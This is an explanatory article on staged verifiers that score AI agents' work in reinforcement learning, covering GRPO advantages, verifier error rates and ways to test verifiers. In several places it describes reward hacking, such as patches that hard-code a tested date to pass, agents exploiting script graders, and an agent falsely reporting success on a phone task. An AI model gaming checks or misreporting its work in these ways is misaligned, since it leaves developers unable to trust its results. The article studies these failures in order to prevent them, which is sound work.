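# Verifier ladders: staged checks as the training signal for AI agents

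## How a verifier turns an agent's attempts into training signal

A verifier ladder is a series of checks, ordered by cost and strength, that together determine how much reward an AI agent earns for each attempt at a task during training. The agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a verifier scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The verifier can be a program, another model or a person. A program can score attempts by the hundred thousand, but it will accept some bad ones. A careful person makes fewer mistakes but can't score that many attempts. A ladder provides some of the person's accuracy at a cost closer to the program's.

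The value of that trade-off depends on how a wrong verdict affects the model, which follows from the arithmetic of the training loop.

### The training loop

Suppose an agent has to fix a library's date parser, which crashes on 29 February. The environment gives it the bug report, a copy of the repository and a command line. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes the process in the usual formal terms. At each step the agent observes a state, which for a language model is the history of the interaction so far, and picks an action, which is a piece of text such as a code edit or a tool call. The environment responds, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of steps. The model being trained is called the *policy* because mathematically it is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. One complete attempt is a *rollout*. *FC-SWE* (2026), a method that trains software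 agents partly on retries of failed attempts, defines a coding attempt as starting from the repository's original state and ending once the verifier has evaluated the submitted patch.

The environment also supplies the check. *RLVE* (2025) defines a verifiable environment as an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. For a Sudoku task, its verifier checks that the grid obeys the rules rather than comparing it with a stored solution, since a puzzle may have many solutions. Likewise, dozens of patches could repair the date parser, so the verifier has to test what the code does.

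*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained an agent in almost exactly this setting. The agent worked in real repositories over many turns, using a command shell inside an isolated container. The project's own unit tests were the only check on whether a patch succeeded. Each task got 16 rollouts. A wrong patch received a reward of 0, and a rollout that left nothing to test, because it crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch, received −0.2.

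This kind of training is generally called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a function that returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A task is "verifiable" if a procedure can check its outcome, though the procedure may check it incorrectly.

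Verifiers stand in for human reviewers because human feedback is too slow and expensive to apply to every candidate, according to Guan, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Search, Verify and Feedback*. Even small projects need many checks. One training run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) made an estimated 199,662 verifier calls, which would take a human reviewer about 33,000 hours at ten minutes each.

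### The group-relative advantage

A reward of 1 means little on a task that the policy nearly always solves, so most current methods turn raw rewards into comparisons. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, lay out the loop in four steps: sample a group of attempts at the same task, score each one, normalise the scores within the group, and update the policy. The normalising step comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it as part of an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each rollout receives an *advantage*:

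advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage therefore depends only on how a rollout compares with others from the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses. The optimiser multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, which is the direction in weight space that makes the rollout more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. Practical versions also limit how far a single update can go. With one reward at the end of a rollout, every token the model wrote gets the same advantage. If one bad edit after thirty turns of sensible file-reading makes the advantage negative, the tokens from those thirty turns get the same negative advantage.

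Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the date bug and the verifier accepts two. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each accepted rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each rejected one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The rarer a verdict is within the group, the larger the advantage is in magnitude. If the verifier had accepted only one of the eight, that rollout would have had an advantage of 2.65 and the rest −0.38. If it had accepted seven, the one rejected rollout would have had −2.65. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no gradient. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports that this is common.

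The implementation changes the exact figures but not their signs. *FC-SWE* scores each rollout using the mean and sample standard deviation of the other seven, which would make the figures 2.27 and −0.59. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which leaves 0.75 and −0.25.

Now suppose one of the two accepted patches is wrong. It checks for the one date that appears in the tests and returns the expected result, without repairing the parser. The tests pass, so the patch gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of 1.73, the same as the genuine repair. The optimiser can't treat the two differently because it works from the eight rewards, not the patches themselves. If the verifier had caught the trick, the wrong patch would have had an advantage of −0.38 and the genuine repair 2.65, so the mistake both reinforces the trick and reinforces the repair less than it should.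 The worst case is a hard task on which the policy has produced no correct patch, because a single accepted wrong patch then gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest that a yes/no reward can give in a group of eight.

Gupta and Joshi remark that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. This happens with ordinary test suites and no adversary. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that a weak suite rewarded apparent false positives in 8.82% of rollouts, and close to half of those were actually wrong code.

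The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct patch, affects training through the same formula. If a third patch in the group of eight was also correct but the verifier rejected it, that patch gets −0.58 instead of the 1.29 it would have got from an accurate verdict, and the update makes a good repair less likely. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that algorithms of this family rely fully on the reward signal, and notes that about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a dataset carefully labelled by trained annotators.

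### False positives, false negatives and J

A *false positive* (FP) is a wrong rollout that the verifier accepts, and the FP rate is the share of wrong rollouts that it accepts. A *false negative* (FN) is a correct rollout that the verifier rejects, and the FN rate is the share of correct rollouts that it rejects. Rad and colleagues combine the two rates into one number, known in statistics as Youden's index:

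J = 1 − FP rate − FN rate

If a test suite accepts 20 of every 100 wrong patches and rejects 10 of every 100 correct ones, its J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. Correct patches then earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, and J is the difference. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is 0, the reward is unrelated to correctness, and when J is negative, wrong patches earn more on average than correct ones. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the sign of J determines whether training improves the policy or ruins it.

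The share of reward that goes to wrong code depends on the proportion of rollouts that are correct, as well as on these rates. If only 5% of rollouts are correct, the same suite accepts 4.5 correct patches and 19 wrong ones per 100 rollouts, so about four-fifths of the reward goes to wrong code. If half of the rollouts are correct, that share falls to 18%, although J is 0.7 in both cases.

J also averages over all the ways a patch can be wrong, so a suite that rejects nearly all bad patches can have a high J and still pass one particular trick every time. A false positive that the policy can learn to produce, deliberately or not, is an *exploitable error*, and you can't detect it from J alone.

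Measuring these quantities requires a way to tell which rollouts are correct. Experimenters choose a check, called the *oracle*, and treat its results as the truth. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses the supplied unit tests as the oracle, though passing a finite set of tests does not establish that a program is right on every input. The choice of oracle depends partly on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi observe that if sound reasoning is part of the goal, a right answer from flawed steps is a false positive. Similarly, someone has to decide whether a patch that fixes the crash but makes the parser ten times slower counts as correct.

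### Cost, strength and a five-stage example

A check's *resource use* is the computing, waiting and human time that one verdict takes. Its *strength* is how closely its verdicts follow the truth. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study the simplest arrangement, a fast, fallible "weak" check backed by a slow, trusted "strong" one. They define false acceptance and false rejection against the strong check's verdict, and measure resource use as the share of responses sent to that check. Ranking more than two checks by strength can be difficult because each has two error rates. A strict test suite may have fewer false positives but more false negatives than a lenient judge, so which is stronger depends on which error does more harm.

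For the date bug, a ladder might have five stages.

| Stage | What a pass establishes | A wrong patch that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The patch builds | The library compiles and loads | One that changes nothing of substance |
| 2. The visible tests pass | Right results on tests the agent can read | One that returns a stored answer for the tested date |
| 3. The held-out tests pass | Right results on tests the agent never had | One that treats 1900 as a leap year, if no test covers 1900 |
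| 4. A model judge approves the change | A second language model found no fault in it | One with the 1900 mistake and a persuasive comment above it |
| 5. A human approves the change | An engineer found no fault in it | One that breaks a module the engineer did not open |

A failure at one stage can be much more informative than a pass at the same stage. A patch that does not build is useless, so the first stage can reject it with little computation, but a successful build is almost no evidence that a patch works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar list of checks for coding agents, running from compilation and type checks through tests to a model judge and human review, and presents it as ordered by reliability. It calls the compiler and the tests "deterministic", but a deterministic check can still be weak, since a compiler will pass the same useless patch every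 time. The model judge may notice faults that no test covers, but it may also approve patches that the held-out tests would reject, so a developer ought to test the assumption that it belongs fourth.

Sending every rollout through all five stages would be too expensive, because people would have to review everything that survives the first four. *Escalation* means sending a rollout from a cheap stage to a stronger one. An *appeal* is an escalation of a rollout that the cheap stage rejected, made to recover false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "appeal" for its rechecks. An *audit* is a trusted check of a sample of rollouts, made to learn how often the ordinary verifier is wrong.

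### Two meanings of "staged"

The table describes several checks on one rollout. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* uses a staged reward of this kind. The policy writes programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that a program meets its specification, and each program's score depends first on whether it builds and then on whether it verifies.

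Some researchers change the reward as training goes on, so the same program could earn one score early and another later. *DHRCL* (Wang, Li and Cheng, 2026) trains code models in three phases, which emphasize first valid syntax, then running without errors, then passing tests and resembling a reference solution in structure. The share of tests passed counts in full throughout. In the syntax phase, the weight on the execution and structure scores equals the average syntax score of the current batch, so those scores count more as the code becomes well formed. To decide when to end a phase, the method fits a line to the last eight measurements of the phase's main score on held-out problems, and moves on after failing twice in a row to find an upward trend. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 50.3% of problems at the first try, against 49.2% with the best rival reward scheme.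 The method also changes how credit is spread across tokens, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the schedule.

A single training recipe can stage checks both over time and within a rollout. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a small model that was first rewarded for the fraction of tests its programs passed. A later phase added a bonus for efficient algorithms, which only a program that passed every test could earn.

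Later checks do not have to be stricter than earlier ones. The training pipeline in *Rufus-Air* (2026) broadly moves from mathematics and coding problems with hard checks towards softer rewards that depend on judges, so that the policy spends less time optimising against a reward it could game. In a verifier ladder, a *stage* is one check on one rollout. Changing the checks' tests, prompts, weights or thresholds produces a new *verifier version*.

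"Verifier ladder" is a descriptive label, not an established term. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) calls cost-saving arrangements of this kind cascades, Kiyani and colleagues write of weak and strong verification, and "staged reward" is the usual phrase when the checks feed a single score. *OpenComputer* (2026), which builds tasks for agents that operate desktop software, has a "verification stack" of programs that inspect an application's internal state, though its layers are not ranked by cost. Related papers use "ladder" with other meanings. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks the kinds of check available for the claims of AI research systems, and places learned verifiers below executable tests because a model used as a verifier can itself be gamed. The "evidence-strength ladder" in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies within a single verifier and determines which evidence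 can settle a verdict. Weaker evidence may support a claim, but only the strongest grade may refute one.

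## Kinds of check, what they cost and how they fail

The ladder for the date bug used a build, two sets of tests, a model judge and a person, but other tasks need other checks. A mathematics task needs a way to compare two answers, and an agent that operates a phone needs a check of what changed on the phone. The common kinds, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are answer matchers, test suites, checks of application state, formal proof checkers, single-call model judges, verifier agents that gather evidence with tools, and human or physical tests. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a check tends to accept wrong work or reject correct work depends more on what it compares and who built it than on its kind.

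### Answer matchers

An answer matcher compares the final answer from a rollout with a reference answer from the dataset. It strips away the surrounding text, rewrites both answers in a standard form and tests whether they match, using string rules, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. It needs no language model. Xin (2026) collected 307,420 verdicts on ordinary processors in *Where the Verifier Fails*, with a five-second limit for each.

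Rule-based matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the source of Gupta and Joshi's main figures, found that at least 99% of the mathematics answers these matchers accepted were right, but that on average they recognised only 86% to 93% of the correct answers. On general science questions they recognised 35% to 58% of the correct answers. Handwritten rules miss some equivalent expressions and are unreliable when the same quantity is given in different units.

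Xin measured false negatives without having anyone judge the answers. Xin took 4,990 reference answers and applied rewrites that can't change the mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection was a mistake. The four configurations accepted 95.2%, 87.3%, 79.9% and 53.8% of the rewrites. The two lowest figures come from the same library, Math-Verify, under different settings. The two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under the library's default setting. The configuration that scored 87.3% never rejected a rewrite, but it crashed or returned no verdict on the other 12.7%. If the training code gives those rollouts a reward of 0, they become false negatives too.

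These percentages describe constructed answers, and a policy won't produce the awkward forms at the same rates. Xin also scored each matcher only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the four tests were not quite the same. Excluding the 2,000 synthetic reference answers, the range is 57.5% to 88.3%. Losses on real rollouts can still be large. Gupta and Joshi report that *TinyV* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. This is not an FN rate, which would be the share of correct responses that were rejected.

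Matchers produce false positives too. One of Xin's configurations tolerated an error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one if the reference answer was at least 10,000, and none if the reference was smaller.

### Test suites

A test suite takes a program or a patch, runs it in an isolated container and compares its behaviour with expected results. Each rollout needs a container and takes as long as the tests run. People spend much more time writing and repairing the tests before training. Rajan (2026) reports in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of software tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. That is about 50 minutes for each of the 480.

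A test suite produces false positives when gaps in its coverage let incorrect code pass. Gupta and Joshi report that when Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave the HumanEval programming problems 80 times as many tests, models' measured success fell by up to 28.9%.

Rajan's corrected results show that a language model acting as an attacker found wrong patches that passed the tests for 11 of 49 sampled tasks (22.4%) in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from bug reports in real software projects. Gupta and Joshi also report this result, but they give the 28.5% from the first version of Rajan's paper, which counted 14 tasks. Comparison with the reference patches later showed that for three of those tasks, the only passing patches were correct. With a stronger model as the attacker, the rate rose to 57.8%, so it depends on the attacker as well as on the tests. Both attackers could read the opening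 lines of the reference fix, which a policy in training could not. Without those lines, the stronger attacker's rate was 32.0%.

These rates count tasks for which an attacker could find a wrong patch that passes, not how often agents submit one. Rajan examined 873 patches from the training data of an open coding agent. All had passed their tests and differed from the reference fix. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix in a case that the bug report described. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and other model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person labelled the patches.

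Tests also reject correct work. An OpenAI audit that Rajan cites found this fault in at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks. Adding tests can make the problem worse. Rajan had a model write new tests to catch known wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Some used a wrong import path, and at least one asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour. Adding such a test to the suite unexamined would replace a false positive with a false negative. Running each new test on the reference patch catches the problem.

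Models can write much better checks than these. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used a model to write symbolic checkers for individual theorems. An author with graduate training in mathematics independently judged 177 of the policy's outputs, 101 that the checkers had accepted and 76 that they had rejected, and traced no error to a faulty checker. With samples this small, the true rate of such faults could still be as high as about 3% among acceptances and 4% among rejections. The kind of task may explain much of the contrast, since a symbolic checker tests a mathematical property of an object it receives, whereas a repair test has to call the right parts of an unfamiliar repository.

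### Checks of application state

When an agent edits a calendar or changes a phone's settings, the result is stored in files, databases and settings. A state check reads these after the rollout ends and compares them with what the task required. The reads are quick. In the phone tasks in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), restoring a saved phone state took about fifteen seconds, and inspecting the device and running the reads took under ten. A person or a model also has to write the check. A model that wrote a checking script for each task used 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds per episode.

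A state check fails when it reads the wrong place or accepts only one of several valid forms of a result. Across phone, desktop and scientific software, the model-written scripts accepted 16.9% to 25.9% of failed episodes and rejected 15.2% to 27.5% of successful ones. Sun and colleagues note that scripts can query the wrong locations when a model writes them without first inspecting the application.

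Those rates were measured against the benchmarks' official checks, which can also be wrong. Sun and colleagues compared the official verdicts on 814 recorded rollouts with those of their own verifier, VeriCUA, and found 81 disagreements. A second model, which received neither verdict, agreed with VeriCUA in 51 of them and with the official check in 20. In the live desktop tests, about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false positives were successes that the official check had wrongly marked as failures.

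Agents sometimes exploit script-based graders, and the rate varies widely between models. Gupta and Joshi cite Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), in which exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3% across 13 frontier models.

### Formal proof checkers

A proof assistant such as Lean takes a statement in a formal language and a proposed proof. Its kernel, a small program that the rest of the system relies on, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that each check takes little compute. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true. Most of the work is in writing that statement and getting the policy to produce a complete proof. The policy gets no reward for a sound argument that leaves one step informal.

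The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, so it cannot detect errors in how the original problem was translated from ordinary words. Suppose an exercise calls for a proof that some equation has no whole-number solution above 2, and the translator mistakenly requires x to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number meets both conditions, so any claim about such an x is true for lack of a counterexample. The kernel correctly accepts a two-line proof, but the exercise remains unsolved. If the translator instead leaves out a condition that the result needs, the formal statement may be false, in which case no correct proof exists. Verified software has the same problem. A date parser that returns 1 January 2000 for every input satisfies a specification that requires only a valid date.

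Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five widely used Lean benchmarks and their forks for such defects. Their automated checkers flagged 4,833 possible defects, of which 398 were certified mechanically, including false theorems, theorems that hold vacuously and unsound axioms. The first figure counts every flag, so it isn't a defect rate. Tests on corrected subsets showed that the defects could raise or lower a system's score.

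Automatically translating words into formal statements raises the error rate again. *JURY-RL* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) translated answers into Lean before trying to prove them, and Gupta and Joshi report 84.5% precision for the whole pipeline. So roughly one accepted answer in six was wrong, even with a proof kernel at the end.

### Single-call judges

A single-call judge is a language model that reads the task, some record of the rollout and perhaps a reference answor a list of criteria, then gives its verdict in one response. It can assess qualities that are hard to test with a program, such as whether an explanation is clear. Sun and colleagues ran three judge designs on recorded web tasks. The judges used 43,000 to 61,000 tokens for four calls, or about 11,000 to 15,000 per call.

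Judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues tested a language-model verifier on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that it accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The rule-based matcher in the same comparison accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. One exception to the pattern is AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones in tests by El Mansouri and colleagues (2026).

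A judge may also be asked to predict something that a program could check directly. In Rajan's repair experiment, a judge predicted whether the reference patch would pass a new test and a particular wrong patch would fail it. Running the tests confirmed only 31 of the 61 positive verdicts it could settle.

Model judges are much less accurate on hard cases. On OSReward, a set of computer-use recordings with human labels, six models from Gemini 3 Flash to Claude Opus 4.8 were 87.0% to 89.7% accurate as single-call judges. On its hard subset, the same models were 57.0% to 69.7% accurate.

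### Verifier agents that gather evidence

A verifier agent can look for evidence beyond the record it receives, which a single-call judge cannot do. VeriCUA, which Sun and colleagues presented in October 2026, examines rollouts by agents that operate phones, desktops and websites. After the agent finishes, VeriCUA inspects the application and what the agent left behind. It uses the instruction and this context to write a list of requirements, some of them mandatory. It then calls tools to take screenshots, read files or query databases, choosing each call based on which requirements remain open.

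VeriCUA uses fixed rules to turn the findings into a verdict. The software around the model rejects any finding that cites a tool call that never ran. The agent's claim to have finished can suggest where to look but can't establish that a requirement holds. On a live machine, one read of stored data can confirm a requirement, but refuting it takes two separate checks. The verdict is success if all mandatory requirements hold, and failure if the evidence refutes any of them. If none is refuted but some remain unresolved, VeriCUA abstains.

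In one phone task, the user asked for a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. A judge that had only the final screenshot accepted the rollout, and so did a model-written script. VeriCUA read the phone's media store and found the extra clips.

One pass takes tens of tool and model calls. It used 39,200 tokens and 97 seconds per episode on phone tasks, and 150,000 to 208,000 tokens on recorded web tasks. The table gives J for the three verifiers, with the FP rate in brackets. J is calculated from the recall and FP rates that Sun and colleagues report, and abstentions count as failures.

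| Environment | Screenshot judge | Model-written state script | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 0.54 (15.4%) | 0.68 (16.9%) | 0.80 (7.7%) |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 0.47 (27.9%) | 0.52 (25.9%) | 0.57 (13.9%) |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 0.35 (24.8%) | 0.51 (21.7%) | 0.55 (5.4%) |

VeriCUA reached a decision on 82%, 78% and 70% of episodes in the three environments, and its accuracy on the episodes it decided was 95.1%, 88.7% and 91.6%. Its errors lean towards rejection. On OSWorld and ScienceBoard it recognised fewer successes than the script did, partly because an abstention on a successful episode counts as a missed success. A training run would also have to decide how to treat abstentions. Giving them a reward of 0 turns some of them into false negatives, while dropping those rollouts wastes computation. Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA's agreement with reference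 labels, so its effect on a policy in training remains an open question.

### Human and physical tests

A human verifier reads or watches a rollout and judges it. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, describes human verdicts as the closest to the intended task, because a person can judge a task that nobody has turned into a rule. But human verdicts are costly and can be subjective or inconsistent. Reference data can also be unreliable. Gupta and Joshi cite Liu and colleagues, who found wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, and Zhu and Kang (2026), who found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks.

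Because these verdicts are scarce, researchers often use them to train a model that can check more work. In a method called reward sketching, a person watches a recording of a robot and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show its progress. Wan and colleagues describe how a model trained on a small set of these curves then scores a much larger collection of recordings. The model's reliability depends on how closely the new recordings resemble those it learned from.

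A physical test runs a robot or an experiment and measures what happens. It takes equipment and real time, and one wrong action can damage the hardware. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes laboratories in which a robot makes a thin film and an instrument measures its conductivity. The measurement shows how that sample behaved, but not whether the result holds under other conditions. It can also be hard to interpret. A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory that synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds, later faced scrutiny over how it had identified them.

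### Whether cost and strength rise together

*Autonomous Research Agents* ranks checks in eight tiers by whether a pass implies that the claim is true and by how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right.

| Tier | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving |
| II | Executable tests and rewards for checked steps | Coding agents |
| III | Physical measurement or simulator | Automated laboratories |
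| IV | Grounding in cited sources | Literature research |
| V | Proxy rewards and learned verifiers | Automated research loops |
| VI | Human expert judgement | Human–AI collaboration |
| VII | Weak signals between agents, and logs | Multi-agent systems |
| VIII | The model's own judgement | Language-model judges |

This order does not depend on cost. The proof kernel is cheap and comes first. The human expert is usually the most expensive check but comes sixth, below an automatic test, because an agent can mislead a person.

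Wan and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. Across the robot verifiers they reviewed, verdicts become less credible as they take fewer resources to produce and come earlier and more often. Wan and colleagues give weight to how closely a check matches the intended task, which favours people, while *Autonomous Research Agents* gives weight to independence from the agent, which favours programs. An engineer who reviews the date patch may know that customers store dates from before 1900, which no test covers. But a persuasive code comment might sway the engineer, and it would not affect the tests.

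The surveys also cover different settings. Wan and colleagues call rule-based checks inexpensive and repeatable once the necessary state information is available. A phone emulator exposes that information directly, while a robot has to infer it from cameras and other sensors. So an inexpensive check can be strong if somebody has already done the work of making the outcome readable and defining success.

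The measured rates fit this account. Cai and colleagues' figures for MATH-500 give a J of about 0.90 for the matcher and 0.50 for the language-model verifier, which costs more per verdict. The order reverses on general questions, where correct answers vary more in form. In *RLPR*, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored how well each kind separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gupta and Joshi report that the rule-based verifier got 0.61 and the model-based one 0.69.

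For agents that operate software, a state check can beat a judge that uses more tokens. The model-written script had a higher J than the screenshot judge in all three of Sun and colleagues' environments. The script may well use more tokens than that judge on its first use, because the judge needs only one short call. But a training run that makes 16 attempts at a task could reuse the script, spreading its 16,200 tokens to about 1,000 per rollout. A judge that reads a whole recording used more than ten times that.

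When Sun and colleagues limited VeriCUA to inspecting the phone's screen, it recognised 57.6% of successful episodes. Letting it read files and databases as well raised this to 87.9% and added no false positives. Those reads took only a few seconds, while writing checks and evaluating what they returned took about five-sixths of VeriCUA's time.

A more thorough check helps most on hard cases. On the hard subset of OSReward, VeriCUA was right 70.4% of the time, against 57.0% for a single-call judge that used the same model. On the full set, VeriCUA was right 87.2% of the time and the single-call judge 87.0%, and the single-call judge did slightly better when successes and failures had equal weight. VeriCUA used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per recording, but on a typical recording the extra computation barely improved accuracy.

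A single rollout can also involve several claims that need different checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* gives the example of chip design, where a program can test how a circuit behaves but a model has to judge some qualities of its layout. Tests can show that the repaired parser handles 29 February, but not that the project's maintainers will find the new code easy to maintain.

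## Testing a verifier before it gives reward

Typical error rates for a kind of check are a poor guide to whether a verifier written for a particular task works. A developer can test the verifier before training by running it on solutions whose correct verdict is already known. A mistake found then does much less harm than one found after the policy has learned from thousands of the verifier's verdicts.

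### Four test cases for the date bug

The verifier should reject the untouched repository, in which the parser is still broken. If the verifier accepts it, perhaps no test calls the parser with 29 February, or the test runner found no tests and reported success. An agent can get this false positive more easily than any other, because it gets full reward for doing nothing.

The verifier should also reject deliberately broken patches, called mutants in software testing. One mutant of the parser fix might return a stored answer for the tested date, another might catch the crash and return 28 February, and a third might treat 1900 as a leap year. Accepting any of them is a false positive, and the accepted mutant usually shows which test is missing. For example, if the verifier accepts the third mutant, the suite needs a test with a date from 1900.

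The verifier should accept the reference solution, which here is the fix that the project's maintainers merged. Rejecting it is a false negative, and the verifier will probably reject other correct patches too, in which case the policy never gets a reward for solving the task. Most of the model-written tests in Rajan's repair experiment rejected the merged fix.

Valid solutions that look nothing like the reference should also pass. Suppose the maintainers fixed the parser by writing a helper function named `is_leap_year`, and a rollout fixed it by calling the standard calendar library instead. A test that imports `is_leap_year` would accept the reference and reject the rollout's valid fix. Running the test on the reference alone would not reveal this false negative.

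A few test cases can expose a broken verifier, but they can't show that its error rate is low. A verifier that rejects all 20 mutants in a test could still accept up to about 14% of similar mutants, since a verifier with a 14% false-positive rate would reject 20 in a row about one time in twenty. Mutants also aren't a random sample of the mistakes a policy makes.

### WorkRover's procedure

*WorkRover* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses all four cases on tasks in which agents do office work across files and applications. Language-model agents prepare the files and write each task and its verifier. A separate agent then attempts the task from the starting files. If it succeeds, the task is possible, and the resulting files become the reference state.

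WorkRover fixes the criteria for success before the agents that build the verifier inspect the reference state. The criteria come only from the instructions and what the agent can see in the workspace. They list the expected outcomes, the allowed edits, the content that must stay unchanged, the requirements every rollout must meet and the evidence that counts. This order matters because any reference solution has features that the task doesn't require. If the reference puts its totals in a sheet named "Summary", a verifier written around it could easily require that name, even though the user never asked for it.

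When a rollout ends, the verifier works through four stages:

1. It checks whether the infrastructure worked. If a fault prevents evaluation, the verdict is "invalid" and the rollout gives no training signal. A crashed check therefore doesn't turn into a false negative. A required file that the agent failed to produce still counts as a failure.
2. It compares the final state with the starting state and checks the differences against the criteria, including whether the agent left protected content alone.
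3. Functional checks test what the files contain, for instance by recomputing totals and examining formulas and units.
4. A model judge assesses only the criteria that programs could not settle. It gets at most one call, has no tools, and must cite the evidence supplied to it or abstain.

A rollout passes if its weighted score reaches a threshold and it meets every mandatory requirement.

Calibration uses the four test cases. The verifier must reject the starting state and the mutants, and accept the reference and valid alternatives from independent attempts. If it fails, WorkRover can repair it and try again, but the criteria stay fixed, so a repair can't succeed by dropping a requirement.

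WorkRover then freezes the verifier and gives it a single admission test on cases kept apart from calibration. If the verifier fails, WorkRover discards the task and returns no feedback, because with feedback the agents could keep adjusting a verifier until it passed those particular cases. One admission threshold applies to the family of mutants that the verifier detects worst, so a verifier that does poorly on one family can fail even if its average detection rate is good.

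He and colleagues measured the effect of repair, the step that rewrites failed candidates, by processing 10,000 task ideas with and without it. Repair raised the share of ideas that produced an admissible task from 49.8% to 74.8% and the rate of valid verifiers from 70.0% to 87.0%. For reinforcement learning, the team built another 20,000 pairs of tasks and verifiers, ran four trial rollouts on each pair and kept 3,200 pairs.

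### Comparing verdicts with labelled rollouts

A verifier that judges every constructed case correctly can still misjudge what real agents do. *ARE* (2025) describes testing a verifier on both constructed cases and real agent runs, using a platform where agents operate a simulated phone. The verifier compares the actions that change something, such as sending an email, with a reference list written by a person. It first checks that the agent used each tool the right number of times, then looks for an agent action that matches each reference action. Exact rules check details such as which email the agent answered, and a language model compares free text. The order and timing of the actions must also fit.

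The developers at Meta first altered the reference actions in ways they knew would keep a solution correct or break it, and checked that the verifier's verdicts matched. Such tests are quick to repeat, but they catch only errors that somebody anticipated, and the altered lists may not resemble anything an agent would do. So the developers also hand-labelled 450 rollouts from agents running on various models.

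The verifier agreed with 98% of the labels. Its precision, the share of accepted rollouts that were correct, was 0.99, and its recall, the share of correct rollouts it accepted, was 0.95. For comparison, the developers gave the same language model all the actions and criteria in one prompt and asked it for a verdict. This judge agreed with 72% of the labels, with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83.

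Those figures are enough to work out the error rates. If p is the share of correct rollouts, then the share of wrong verdicts is

p × (1 − recall) + p × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the judge this equals 0.28, so p is about 0.31. The judge alone therefore accepted about a third of the wrong rollouts and had a J of about 0.5. The staged verifier accepted fewer than 1% of them and had a J of about 0.94, even though both used the same model.

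That result depends on how the tasks were designed. The verifier assumes that only one set of changes solves each task, and the task writers had to word their instructions accordingly. An agent that sends the right message through the phone's other messaging app fails. The labels record the verdict expected from the verifier, so they may not expose errors caused by this assumption. On the date bug, which has many correct patches, a verifier of this design would often reject good work.

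*OpenComputer* adds a test protocol for verifiers that inspect desktop software. A coding agent writes each verifier along with a test plan, which includes cases that should pass and others that should fail. The agent runs these tests against the real application in a sandbox, using documents with realistic structure. The plan also covers error conditions, such as a missing argument, a file path that doesn't exist or an application that isn't running. Whatever fails is debugged and retested.

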